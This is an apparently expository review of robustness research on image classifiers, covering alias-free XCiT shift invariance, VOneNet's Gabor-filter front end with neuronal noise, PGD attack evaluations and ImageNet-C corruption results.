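Michaeli and Soudry (2025) set out to make a transformer invariant to fractional shifts. They started from XCiT, a vision transformer with an unusual form of attention. In both forms below, $X$ is a table with one row per token and one column per channel, and the network computes three tables $Q$, $K$ and $V$ from it by multiplying $X$ by learned weights. Ordinary self-attention is

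$$\mathrm{SA}(X) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

where $d$ is the number of channels in $K$. The product $QK^{\top}$ compares every token with every other token. XCiT uses cross-covariance attention,

$$\mathrm{XCA}(X) = V\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{K^{\top}Q}{t}\right),$$

where $t$ is a learned number and each column of $K$ and $Q$ first has its length scaled to one. The product $K^{\top}Q$ compares channels instead of tokens. This form is shift-equivariant for three reasons.

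1. Each column of $X$ is a feature map, and the columns of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are fixed mixtures of those maps. If the image shifts, they all shift by the same amount.
2. Each entry of $K^{\top}Q$ multiplies two maps position by position and adds up the products. If both maps shift together, the sum stays the same.
3. The softmax therefore receives the same numbers as before and returns the same weights. The output mixes the columns of $V$ with these weights, so it shifts exactly as $V$ does.

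The second step also holds for fractional shifts, which is less obvious. A shift by $\Delta$ multiplies the frequency-$\omega$ part of each map by the factor $e^{i\omega\Delta}$. With $\tilde K_a$ and $\tilde Q_b$ for the Fourier transforms of two columns,

$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \tilde K_a(\omega)e^{i\omega\Delta}\left(\tilde Q_b(\omega)e^{i\omega\Delta}\right)^{*} d\omega = \frac{1}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \tilde K_a(\omega)\,\tilde Q_b(\omega)^{*}\, d\omega,$$

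because a factor times its own complex conjugate is 1. For example, the maps [1,0,−1,0] and [1,1,−1,−1] have a product of 2. After a half-pixel shift they become [.71,.71,−.71,−.71] and [0,1.41,0,−1.41], and their product is still 2.

The rest of the network needed more changes. XCiT shrinks the image through a series of convolutions with small strides, and Michaeli and Soudry put an ideal low-pass filter before each reduction. A single filter for a stride of 16 would have removed nearly all the fine detail in the photograph. They used the alias-free normalisation from their CNN and removed the position codes. Removing the codes alone raised the accuracy of the smallest model, XCiT-Nano, from 70.4% to 70.7%. They also kept GELU, with upsampling and filtering around it, so the finished model is nearly but not exactly shift-invariant. Polynomial activations would have made the invariance exact,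 but they lowered the accuracy of the alias-free XCiT-Nano from 70.4% to 65.8%. Most of that loss came from the convolutions that create the tokens.

The table shows the ImageNet results for cyclic shifts. Worst-case accuracy covers whole-pixel shifts of up to six pixels in each direction, or shifts of up to three pixels in half-pixel steps.

| XCiT model | Accuracy | Consistency, whole-pixel | Consistency, half-pixel | Worst-case accuracy, whole-pixel | Worst-case accuracy, half-pixel |
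|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano, plain | 70.4% | 83.7% | 82.0% | 50.9% | 52.9% |
| Nano, APS | 68.4% | 100.0% | 87.5% | 68.4% | 62.9% |
| Nano, alias-free | 70.5% | 99.2% | 98.7% | 69.9% | 69.5% |
| Small, plain | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 70.9% | 71.3% |
| Small, APS | 81.3% | 100.0% | 94.0% | 81.3% | 78.2% |
| Small, alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 81.3% | 81.1% |

An adversary who can choose the shift lowers the plain nano model's accuracy by almost 20 points, but the alias-free version's by at most one. The alias-free version also loses almost no clean accuracy, unlike the alias-free CNN. Differences of 0.1 or 0.2 points are too small to interpret, because a different batch size alone changed accuracy by 0.3 points for the plain and alias-free nano models and by 1.5 points for the APS version.

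The alias-free small model also had higher worst-case accuracy than plain XCiT, APS, Swin-T, the hybrid CvT-13 and the much larger ViT-Base, both under crop shifts and under fractional shifts with ordinary bilinear interpolation. ViT-Base lost the most accuracy under crop shifts, but Michaeli and Soudry were surprised that it did better than plain XCiT, Swin and CvT under the fractional shifts.

The benefit in percentage points shrinks as the network grows. The alias-free changes add 15.5 points of whole-pixel consistency to the nano model and 8.1 to the small one, and they raise worst-case accuracy by 19.0 and 10.4 points. Extra data can't explain the difference, because all the models trained on the same ImageNet photographs for 400 epochs. The plain small model is more consistent to begin with, perhaps because it is also more accurate. The changes still remove about 95% of the inconsistent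 predictions at both sizes.

Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and a larger network isn't always more consistent. After Michaeli and Soudry fine-tuned the models on CIFAR-100, the plain small model (87.4%) was less consistent than the plain nano model (89.4%).

Other results on small datasets weaken the idea that built-in invariance makes up for a lack of data. Michaeli and Soudry trained both sizes from scratch on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Stanford Cars (photographs of car models). The alias-free version was less accurate than the plain one in all six comparisons, by 0.7 to 1.9 points. With ImageNet pretraining, the alias-free small model was more accurate on all three datasets, by 0.2 to 0.4 points.

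On eight A6000 cards, the plain version of the small model took 69 hours to train, the APS version 98 and the alias-free version 487, about seven times as long as the plain one. The comparison is not exact, because the plain model used batches of 1,024 images and the others 512. Michaeli and Soudry attribute most of the extra time to the Fourier transforms in the upsampling and downsampling steps, which graphics cards don't yet run efficiently.

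### Corrupted images

Exact shift invariance ensures that all shifted copies of a noisy photograph get the same label, but not that the label is correct, so it doesn't directly guarantee robustness to noise, fog or blur. Chaman and Dokmanić didn't use ImageNet-C. Their closest test erased random square patches from CIFAR-10 images. As the patches grew, consistency fell for the networks with a blur or shifted training images, but stayed at 100% for APS. The most accurate network at every patch size combined APS with a blur, so the accuracy results don't isolate the effect of exact invariance.

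Michaeli and colleagues used ImageNet-C to test shifts on corrupted images. For each image, they searched for the worst fractional shift of up to one pixel. The alias-free ConvNeXt lost no accuracy to these shifts at any severity. For the plain and APS networks, the loss grew with severity, from 5% of their accuracy to as much as 23%. (The paper's text attributes these losses to the alias-free network, evidently by mistake.) Noise and blur therefore make learned shift invariance less reliable, and built-in invariance prevents that. Michaeli and colleagues report no mCE and don't claim that the alias-free network makes fewer errors on unshifted corrupted images.

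Michaeli and Soudry report no results on ImageNet-C or ImageNet-P for the Alias-Free ViT. None of these three sets of experiments shows that exact shift invariance lowers corruption error.

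## VOneNet: a fixed model of V1 in front of a standard network

VOneNet replaces a network's first layers with a fixed model of V1, whereas BlurPool and its successors change how the network reduces resolution. Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) proposed the design in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* after finding that networks whose responses resemble those of V1 are harder to fool with very small white-box attacks.

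### The correlation between V1 and robustness

They compared 30 networks trained on ImageNet, including AlexNet, VGG, DenseNet and ResNet models. Three were ResNet-50s with adversarial training.

To measure the match with V1, they used recordings of 102 macaque neurons responding to 450 images of textures and noise, each shown 20 times. For each network, they found the layer that best predicted the responses to 135 of the images. They then fitted a weighted sum of that layer's units to each neuron and tested it on images not used in the fitting. The score is the share of the neuron's variation that the network explains, adjusted for how consistently the neuron responds to the same image.

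The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD). It takes a small step in the direction that most increases the network's loss, moves the image back inside a fixed budget if the step has left it, and repeats:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\left[x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_{x} L(f(x_t), y)\right)\right],$$

where $L$ is the loss for the correct label $y$ and $\alpha$ is the step size. Dapello and colleagues used three kinds of budget. An $L_\infty$ budget limits the change to any single pixel value, an $L_2$ budget limits the square root of the summed squared changes, and an $L_1$ budget limits the sum of the absolute changes. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the budgets were 1/1020, 0.15 and 40. Ordinary image files store 256 levels per colour, so 1/1020 is a quarter of one level, too little for a normal screen to display.

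Accuracy under these attacks rose with the explained variance in V1, with a correlation of $r = 0.85$. The three adversarially trained networks scored highest on both, but the correlation was still 0.73 without them. Dividing attacked accuracy by clean accuracy raised the correlation to 0.94, so differences in clean accuracy don't explain the pattern. With attack budgets four times as large, the correlation was 0.82.

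Later studies support part of this. Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, also found that more robust networks predict macaque V1 better. *Brain-like representational straightening of natural movies in robust feedforward neural networks* (2023) reports that training on noisy images is enough to improve the match, and that adversarially trained networks show a negative correlation or none. The pattern doesn't extend to V4 and IT, two later areas of the visual pathway, where *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found that nine adversarially robust networks matched recordings no better than ordinary networks did. V1 may not be the best area to copy. When *Probing Human Visual Robustness with Neurally-Guided Deep Neural Networks* (2024) used human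 brain data to guide training, data from V1 gave no more robustness than data from higher areas.

VOneNet itself gives the strongest reason to doubt that matching V1 causes robustness. Versions with and without its noise explain V1 about equally well, but their accuracy under attack differs by 30 percentage points. Dapello and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship between V1 match and robustness is far from resolved.

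### The Gabor filters

The fixed part of the network is the VOneBlock, which follows a classical description of V1 neurons: a linear filter, a nonlinearity and random variation in the response. Its filters are Gabor filters, patches of parallel stripes that fade out towards the edges. Standard CNNs often learn similar filters in their first layer. At position $(x,y)$, the weight of a Gabor filter is

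$$G(x,y) = \frac{1}{2\pi\sigma_x\sigma_y}\exp\left[-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x_r^2}{\sigma_x^2}+\frac{y_r^2}{\sigma_y^2}\right)\right]\cos(2\pi f x_r+\phi),$$

$$x_r = x\cos\theta + y\sin\theta,\qquad y_r = -x\sin\theta + y\cos\theta.$$

The angle $\theta$ sets the orientation of the stripes, so $x_r$ is the distance across them and $y_r$ the distance along them. The frequency $f$ sets how close together the stripes are, and the phase $\phi$ sets where they fall within the patch. The widths $\sigma_x = n_x/f$ and $\sigma_y = n_y/f$ make the size of the patch a multiple of the stripe spacing. The cosine in the paper's supplement lacks $x_r$, evidently by mistake, since the filter would then have no stripes. The standard form, as in the *Tutorial on Gabor Filters*, includes position in the cosine.

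Each of the 512 channels has its own values for these parameters. Dapello and colleagues sampled the orientations, frequencies and shapes from distributions that neurophysiologists had measured in V1, and the phases from a uniform distribution. Each filter takes input from only one of the three colour channels.

In VOneNet, the image spans 8 degrees of the visual field, so a 224-pixel image has 28 pixels per degree. At the highest spatial frequency allowed, 5.6 cycles per degree, one cycle of a filter's stripes is therefore 5 pixels wide. The filters vary so much in size that they need a 25-by-25 grid, compared with 7 by 7 in ResNet-50's first layer.

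The VOneBlock applies its filters with a stride of four, which reduces the image from 224 to 56 pixels with no blur. A grid that samples every fourth pixel can represent only waves at least 8 pixels long, or at most 3.5 cycles per degree. Some filters respond to finer stripes, so their outputs can alias. Dapello and colleagues tested attacks and corruptions but not consistency under shifts, so the effect of any aliasing on stability is unknown.

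### Simple and complex cells

Half of the channels imitate simple cells, V1 neurons that respond to stripes in one particular position. For these, the VOneBlock applies a ReLU to the filter's output. The other 256 channels imitate complex cells, which respond to stripes of the right orientation and spacing wherever they fall within a small region. Each complex cell combines two Gabor filters that are identical except that their phases differ by a quarter of a cycle:

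$$C = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{g_{\phi}^2 + g_{\phi+\pi/2}^2},$$

where $g$ is the output of a filter. The table shows both kinds of cell responding to a set of matching stripes as it moves sideways, with the largest filter output set to 1.

| Movement of the stripes | Output of the two filters | Simple cell | Complex cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0 | 1 | .71 |
| A quarter of a cycle | 0, 1 | 0 | .71 |
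| Half a cycle | −1, 0 | 0 | .71 |
| Three quarters of a cycle | 0, −1 | 0 | .71 |

For the finest filters, a quarter of a cycle is little more than a pixel, so a simple cell's response can vanish after a one-pixel shift while the complex cell's stays the same. The output of complex cells therefore changes slowly across the image, so the coarse sampling affects it less.

### Neuronal noise

A V1 neuron responds differently each time an animal sees the same image. The number of spikes (electrical pulses) it fires roughly follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The VOneBlock imitates this variability by adding random noise to every unit.

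The noise must have a realistic size relative to the response. Dapello and colleagues therefore rescale the activations to match spike counts in V1 over 25 milliseconds, which average 0.324 in response to an image and 0.073 without one. They add the noise and then undo the rescaling. As Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, describe the released code, an activation $z$ becomes

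$$\tilde z = z + \frac{\sqrt{az+b}}{a}\,\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1),$$

with $a = 0.35$ and $b = 0.07$. The term $az+b$ is the unit's average spike count. For a count of 0.324, the noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.324} = 0.57$ spikes, so it is larger than the response itself. The back end can still classify the image because it combines many noisy units.

The noise follows a normal distribution because Poisson counts are whole numbers, which would break the gradient. Attacks would then fail for a technical reason rather than because the network is robust. In the formula above, the random number $\varepsilon$ doesn't depend on the image, so an attacker can compute gradients all the way back to the pixels. The noise stays on after training, so the network can give slightly different outputs for the same photograph.

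### Connecting the back end

A trained 1-by-1 convolution, the transition layer, reduces the 512 channels to the 64 that the rest of ResNet-50 takes as input. The VOneBlock and the transition layer replace ResNet-50's first convolution, batch normalisation, ReLU and max-pooling. Everything after the VOneBlock trains on ImageNet in the ordinary way, for 70 epochs with random crops and mirrored images.

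Dapello and colleagues say that the design adds no training overhead, meaning that it needs no special training procedure. The filters still take computation. Each of the 256 simple cells needs one filter and each of the 256 complex cells needs two, so a direct calculation takes 768 × 25 × 25 × 56 × 56, or about 1.5 billion, multiplications. That is more than a third of what all of ResNet-50 needs.

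The VOneBlock explained 37.5% of the variance in the V1 recordings, more than any normally trained network in the comparison and about as much as the adversarially trained ones. With Gabor parameters from an earlier study, it explained 29.6%.

### Results on ResNet-50

The main comparison is between VOneResNet-50, an ordinary ResNet-50 and two ResNet-50s trained for robustness. One had adversarial training with an $L_\infty$ budget of 4/255. The other was trained on images with noise chosen to cause errors and on artificially stylised photographs, which gave the best published results on ImageNet-C at the time. The white-box score averages six PGD attacks, which use the three budgets above and budgets four times as large (1/255 for $L_\infty$).

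| ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | White-box attacks | ImageNet-C | Mean of attacks and ImageNet-C | Mean of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% | 27.6% | 43.6% |
| Adversarial training | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% | 42.3% | 49.0% |
| Adversarial noise and Stylized ImageNet | 74.1% | 17.3% | 52.6% | 34.9% | 48.0% |
| VOneResNet-50 | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% | 45.6% | 54.3% |

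The paper's abstract reports an 18% improvement over the base network, which is an 18.0-point rise in the mean of accuracy under attack and accuracy on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C. Accuracy under attack rose by 34.7 points and accuracy on corrupted images by 1.2, contributing 17.4 and 0.6 points to the rise in the mean.

VOneResNet-50's lead over the specially trained networks also depends on weighting the scores in the mean equally. If white-box attacks counted for less than about 27% of the mean, the network trained on noisy and stylised images would come first. If they counted for more than about 87%, the adversarially trained network would. VOneNet's main advantage over adversarial training is that it loses 3.9 points of clean accuracy instead of 13.2, with nearly the same accuracy against very small attacks.

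On corruptions alone, BlurPool did better. Zhang's ResNet-50 with Bin-5 gained about 2.5 points on ImageNet-C and 0.9 on clean images. But VOneNet's small gain is more impressive given its lower clean accuracy. Going by the trend between ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, an ordinary network with 71.7% clean accuracy would score around 35% on ImageNet-C, about five points below VOneResNet-50. This estimate is rough, for the same reasons as the one for BlurPool.

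The comparison between the ordinary ResNet-50 and VOneResNet-50 is sounder than many others in this literature, because Dapello and colleagues trained both networks themselves, three times each, with identical settings. The standard deviation of the ImageNet-C score across runs was only 0.3 points for each network. Adding a VOneBlock to the front of two other networks, AlexNet and CORnet-S (a recurrent network modelled on the primate visual areas), also made them much more accurate under attack.

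### Removing one component at a time

Dapello and colleagues then trained six variants of VOneResNet-50, each with one part of the VOneBlock removed or changed. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to the full network.

| Change to the VOneBlock | White-box attacks | ImageNet-C | Clean images | Mean of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gabor parameters drawn uniformly | +0.4 | −1.1 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
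| No filters above 2 cycles per degree | −3.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 | −2.2 |
| No filters below 2 cycles per degree | −1.6 | −0.7 | +0.1 | −0.7 |
| No complex cells | −4.5 | +0.6 | +0.8 | −1.0 |
| No simple cells | −2.0 | −4.8 | −2.1 | −3.0 |
| No noise | −30.6 | +1.5 | +2.6 | −8.8 |

The model's noise matters far more than any other component for resisting attacks. Without it, white-box accuracy is 20.5%, only four points above the ordinary ResNet-50. But the version without noise does better than the full model on clean images (74.3%) and corrupted ones (41.5%). Compared with the ResNet-50, it gains 2.7 points on ImageNet-C, close to BlurPool's gain, and loses 1.3 points on clean images. Someone who cares more about fog or camera noise than attacks would do better to leave the model's noise out.

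The paper concludes that all the components work together to improve robustness. The table supports this for attacks, apart from the uniform Gabor parameters, but not for corruptions, where removing three of the six parts improved robustness. Drawing the Gabor parameters uniformly instead of from the measured V1 distributions did not significantly change the mean score across attacks and corruptions, so this experiment gives little support for copying V1 so closely. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) later found a clearer benefit from using the measured values on smaller images.

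Noise and filters reinforce each other. The filters and cell types without noise account for about 3.4 points of the 18-point gain in mean accuracy under attacks and corruptions. Adding the same kind of noise after the first block of an ordinary ResNet-50 gave less than half the gain, or under 9 points, so at least 5 points come from combining the two.

As the number of channels increased from 64 to 1,024, accuracy on clean and corrupted images rose, but accuracy under attack was highest with 64 or 128 channels. Dapello and colleagues chose 512 as a compromise.

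### Which corruptions improve

The next table breaks down accuracy on ImageNet-C. The two right-hand columns were calculated by applying the published changes for two of the variants to the full network's accuracy.

| Corruption | ResNet-50 | VOneResNet-50 | Without noise | Without filters above 2 cycles per degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29.6% | 34.6% | 36.8% | 41.4% |
| Shot noise | 27.9% | 33.4% | 35.6% | 40.7% |
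| Impulse noise | 24.5% | 31.9% | 34.0% | 38.9% |
| Defocus blur | 38.8% | 37.8% | 41.1% | 43.4% |
| Frosted glass blur | 26.1% | 35.7% | 30.2% | 47.2% |
| Motion blur | 37.9% | 37.4% | 38.3% | 41.1% |
| Zoom blur | 34.5% | 34.0% | 34.9% | 40.1% |
| Snow | 30.1% | 25.2% | 27.7% | 26.6% |
| Frost | 36.7% | 36.8% | 37.1% | 36.1% |
| Fog | 43.6% | 30.1% | 42.1% | 20.6% |
| Brightness | 66.8% | 62.4% | 65.0% | 57.2% |
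| Contrast | 38.8% | 28.5% | 38.5% | 24.1% |
| Elastic distortion | 44.8% | 48.7% | 45.9% | 51.1% |
| Pixelation | 47.0% | 63.3% | 59.3% | 65.2% |
| JPEG compression | 55.1% | 61.0% | 57.0% | 56.4% |

The average gain of 1.2 points combines changes of more than 10 points in both directions. VOneResNet-50 gains 16.3 points on pixelation, but its average gain over the other 14 corruptions is less than 0.2 points. It does better on noise but loses 13.5 points on fog and 10.3 on reduced contrast.

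The neuronal noise causes almost all of the loss on fog and contrast, since accuracy returns nearly to ResNet-50's level without it. This is probably because these corruptions weaken the responses more than they weaken the noise. For example, a unit that responds with 0.25 spikes above a baseline of 0.07 has noise with a standard deviation of 0.57, so the response is 44% of the noise. If the contrast falls to a quarter, the response shrinks to 0.06 spikes, but the noise falls only to 0.36 because the baseline contributes noise even when there is no image, so the response is only 17% of the noise.

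Removing the filters above 2 cycles per degree has a similar effect to a strong blur, because the remaining filters, whose stripes repeat every 14 pixels or more, ignore most fine detail. Accuracy rises by about 7 points on noise and on blur, but falls by 9.5 on fog and 4.7 on clean images. BlurPool's wider filters had a milder form of this trade-off. VOneNet differs from BlurPool on blur corruptions, however. The full VOneBlock greatly improves accuracy on frosted glass blur but slightly reduces it on the other three blurs.

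An independent test found an even smaller average gain. Machiraju, Choung and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Advocacy of Bio-inspired Models for Robust Image Recognition*, measured 38.2% for VOneNet on ImageNet-C and 38.1% for its baseline. Their figures put VOneNet 13.0 points below the baseline on fog and 8.5 points below on contrast, although they write that biologically inspired models perform excellently on these corruptions. VOneNet did beat adversarially trained networks on both.

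### Why noise helps against attacks

A small attack changes each unit's response slightly. If random noise already changes the response by more than the attack does, the attacked image produces responses that the clean image could also have produced. The back end has learned to give these responses the same label.

Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, tested this idea by examining how networks represent many attacked versions of a single image. In an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the versions stay close together from layer to layer. In VOneNet, they spread out, but under weak attacks they remain about as easy to separate from other images as the clean versions are. The two defences therefore work differently. The study also found that noise creates a trade-off between accuracy on clean images and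 accuracy on attacked ones.

The protection is limited because the spread has a limited size. An attacker can also change thousands of units at once in a coordinated way. When the back end combines the units, independent noise averages out, but the coordinated changes add up.

The noise also affects what the back end learns. Dapello and colleagues turned the noise off in a trained VOneResNet-50 during both the attack and the classification, and the network kept more than half of its gain in white-box accuracy. Most of the benefit therefore comes from training with noise inside the network. Adding noise to the training images isn't enough, since the network trained on noisy and stylised images reached only 17.3% under attack.

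### How strong were the attacks?

Random noise makes a network difficult to evaluate. It can hide the gradient, so that an attack fails even though harmful changes exist within the budget. This is called gradient masking. Each run of a VOneNet uses fresh noise, so the gradient from one run may point in a misleading direction. Dapello and colleagues therefore ran the network ten times at every PGD step and followed the average gradient,

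$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x L(f_{\varepsilon_i}(x_t), y),\qquad k = 10,$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is the noise in run $i$. Each attack took 64 steps, on 5,000 validation images. Averaging made the attack stronger, mostly at the largest $L_\infty$ budget.

| Budget | VOneResNet-50 accuracy, one gradient per step | VOneResNet-50 accuracy, average of ten |
|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$, 1/1020 | 63.4% | 61.9% |
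| $L_\infty$, 1/255 | 36.4% | 30.3% |
| $L_2$, 0.15 | 65.2% | 65.3% |
| $L_2$, 0.6 | 45.3% | 44.3% |
| $L_1$, 40 | 64.4% | 64.2% |
| $L_1$, 160 | 42.2% | 40.4% |

In Dapello and colleagues' other checks for gradient masking, accuracy fell steadily to zero as the perturbation budget grew, and attacks with more steps did more damage. However, a noisy network can pass these standard tests even when its robustness comes from masking. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) gives an example and recommends attacks that average over the noise, as their attacks do.

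An October 2020 revision of the preprint added further controls. At the 1/255 budget, a search over step sizes and up to 128 gradients per step reduced VOneResNet-50's accuracy on 500 images from 29.2% to 26.0%. Increasing the steps to 1,000 lowered it by another half point. The ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.8%. The revision also included the Brendel and Bethge attack, which starts from an image the network already misclassifies and searches along the border between classes for a smaller change. With the noise switched off, the attack gave nearly the same results as PGD. These checks make it unlikely that masking explains much of the gain at these budgets.

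The main limitation is the small budgets. The largest $L_\infty$ change tested is 1/255, a single level of colour, while the adversarially trained network in the comparison was trained against changes of 4/255. VOneResNet-50 falls to nearly chance at 4/255, as the ordinary ResNet-50 does at 1/255, so it can withstand changes about four times as large. Testing only up to 1/255 shows this gain clearly but leaves out the range where adversarial training is much stronger.

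### Independent attacks

Machiraju and colleagues tested VOneNet on ImageNet with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, at $L_\infty$ budgets from 0.25/255 to 8/255. Again, the biologically inspired models they tested were about as accurate as adversarially trained networks at the small budgets, and sometimes more accurate, but fell well behind at 4/255 and 8/255.

Su and Kempe tested the VOneBlock on CIFAR-10 with an attack budget of 8/255, which is common for that dataset, and a network of only three convolutional layers. They used a 20-step PGD attack that averaged ten gradients at each step, and AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. The table includes versions in which they replaced the noise or the filters, and the wavelet scattering transform, another fixed front end.

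| First layer | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOneBlock | 58.7% | 9.5% | 27.6% |
| VOneBlock, uniform noise (standard deviation 0.35) | 63.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |
| VOneBlock, no noise | 64.4% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Random fixed filters, V1 noise | 68.3% | 0.1% | 11.3% |
| Ordinary layer, adversarial training | 58.1% | 31.5% | 26.2% |
| Scattering transform, uniform noise (standard deviation 0.1) | 56.3% | 20.7% | 39.8% |
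| Scattering transform, no noise | 76.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Under PGD, the VOneBlock network's accuracy is slightly below the 10% expected from random guessing and less than a third of the accuracy from adversarial training. Su and Kempe conclude that VOneNet is only slightly robust at standard perturbation budgets, and that neither its filters nor its noise works on its own.

The AutoAttack results, which seem to favour the VOneBlock over adversarial training, aren't reliable for noisy networks. AutoAttack should be at least as strong as plain PGD, and it is against the adversarially trained network, but it is much weaker against the VOneBlock. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) also found AutoAttack weaker than PGD against other random defences, and explains that attacks on such networks should raise the average loss instead of stopping at an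 image that fools the network once. The version of AutoAttack for random networks also contains only gradient attacks, as *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) points out. That study describes networks with an added front end that lost only a few points of accuracy to ordinary PGD, while an attack designed to get round gradient masking succeeded almost every time.

Su and Kempe's comparison of noise types is also hard to interpret, because their uniform noise may have been too weak. They found that uniform noise removed nearly all of the VOneBlock's robustness and concluded that the V1 form of noise is necessary. But by their formula, the V1 noise has a standard deviation of at least $\sqrt{0.07}/0.35 = 0.76$, even for a silent unit, whereas their uniform noise had at most 0.35. In the 2021 study of ImageNet networks, Dapello, Feather and colleagues scaled uniform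 noise to the VOneBlock's average level, and that network performed about as well as the original on both clean and attacked images. The attacks in that study were small, but the result suggests that the amount of noise matters more than its exact form.

Results with the scattering transform also cast doubt on the need for a detailed V1 model. The transform filters the image with wavelets (small wave patterns similar to Gabor filters) at several scales and orientations, takes the size of each response as a complex cell does, and averages the results over a neighbourhood. It uses no data from recordings of neurons. With a little uniform noise, it kept more than twice as much accuracy under PGD as the VOneBlock, but lost 2.4 points of accuracy on clean images. Su and Kempe tested it only on CIFAR-10 with their three-layer network.

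## Later front ends: which parts of early vision help

Su and Kempe's wavelet results suggest that a fixed front end can work without data from neurons. Five other studies instead pursue the idea that closer copies of early vision make a network more robust. Tiago Marques, a joint first author of the VOneNet paper, co-wrote all five, so most of this evidence comes from one group.

Three of the five studies used Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training photographs in 200 classes, each 64 pixels wide. They tested robustness on Tiny ImageNet-C, which applies the same 15 corruptions to images of this size. A plain ResNet-18 classifies about 58% of the clean images correctly but only 22% or 23% of the corrupted ones, so a gain of one percentage point on corrupted images is a relative gain of more than 4%. The studies mostly quote relative gains, but the averages given below in percentage points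 are plain means of their published accuracies over the 15 corruptions. These means are also more reliable than the results for single corruptions, because the papers seem to label some of the columns for digital corruptions in different orders.

### How closely must the filters match V1?

In a 2020 ablation by Dapello and colleagues, the model lost about one point on ImageNet-C when the VOneBlock's Gabor parameters were drawn uniformly instead of from the measured V1 distributions. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* repeated the comparison on Tiny ImageNet in 2023 and reported a relative loss of 8.72%.

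| | 2020 ablation | 2023 study |
|---|---|---|
| Images | ImageNet, 224 pixels | Tiny ImageNet, 64 pixels |
| Back end | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 |
| Neuronal noise | On | Off |
| Stripe frequencies, cycles per degree | 0.5 to 5.6 | 0.5 to 11.3 |
| Corrupted images, plain network | 38.8% | 22.1% |
| Corrupted images, measured V1 parameters | 40.0% | 23.9% |
| Corrupted images, uniform parameters | 38.9% | 21.8% |
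| Loss from uniform parameters, in points | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Loss from uniform parameters, relative | 2.8% | 8.7% |

The second loss is about twice the first in percentage points, and the rest of the apparent gap comes from the lower baseline on Tiny ImageNet. In both experiments, the V1 front end with uniform parameters is no better on corrupted images than the plain network, so the measured parameters account for its whole average gain, which is small.

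To find the cause, the 2023 study grouped the filters by stripe frequency and size. It roughly estimated each group's influence on the rest of the network by multiplying the number of filters, their average response and the average size of the weights that the next layer had learned for them. Filters of the same kind responded similarly in both versions, and the next layer gave them similar weights (a correlation of 0.75 over 19 groups). But the groups' influence in one version was uncorrelated with their influence in the other (0.18 across all 30 groups), because the numbers of filters differed.

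The uniform version contains many very small filters with very high spatial frequencies. The biological version has few of these because size and frequency are linked in V1. These filters also respond the most strongly. One sentence in the paper calls them large, but its discussion and response maps indicate that they are small. A filter's size is $\sigma_x = n_x/f$, where $f$ is its spatial frequency, and $n_x$ went as low as 0.1. At 8 cycles per degree and 32 pixels per degree, $\sigma_x$ is then 0.4 pixels. A filter this small can't fit a striped pattern, so it does little more than copy single pixels, along with any noise in them.

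This could also explain why the loss was larger in 2023. The Tiny ImageNet filters go up to twice the frequency of the ImageNet ones, which allows more combinations that V1 avoids. The small network, the smaller training set and the missing neuronal noise may matter too, and no experiment separates these factors.

The study rejects the simpler explanation that the biological version merely filters out fine detail, because both versions have similar numbers of high-frequency filters and the biological one is slightly better on clean images (56.6% against 55.7%). It was also better on all 15 corruptions. But the experiment compared only two ways of choosing the parameters, which is not enough to support the word "necessary" in the title. A hand-written rule that excludes tiny filters with fine stripes might work just as well as the measured distributions.

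### Averaging several versions of V1

The 2020 ablations also showed that removing a part of the VOneBlock often helps with some corruptions and hurts with others. In *Combining Different V1 Brain Model Variants to Improve Robustness to Image Corruptions*, Baidya, Dapello and colleagues (2021) tried to combine the benefits by training eight networks on Tiny ImageNet, each with a different VOneBlock and a ResNet-18 back end, and averaging their outputs. The VOneBlocks differed in their range of stripe frequencies, mix of simple and complex cells, or amount of noise.

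| Network | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 58.9% | 23.2% |
| Standard VOneResNet-18 | 52.3% | 24.5% |
| Only frequencies below 2 cycles per degree | 39.0% | 27.3% |
| Only 2 to 5.6 cycles per degree | 49.3% | 30.0% |
| Only above 5.6 cycles per degree | 54.6% | 22.8% |
| Only simple cells | 52.8% | 26.4% |
| Only complex cells | 47.9% | 19.2% |
| No noise | 56.0% | 24.1% |
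| Average of the eight V1 versions | 59.3% | 31.0% |
| Average of eight standard VOneResNet-18s | 56.8% | 27.9% |
| Average of eight ResNet-18s | 62.9% | 25.3% |

The ensemble gained 7.8 points on corrupted images over a single ResNet-18, without losing clean accuracy. The paper's figure of 38% is the average of the relative gains in the four corruption categories. The relative gain is 34% when calculated from the two mean accuracies. The differences between the versions matter, since eight standard VOneResNet-18s that differed only in their random seeds scored three points lower.

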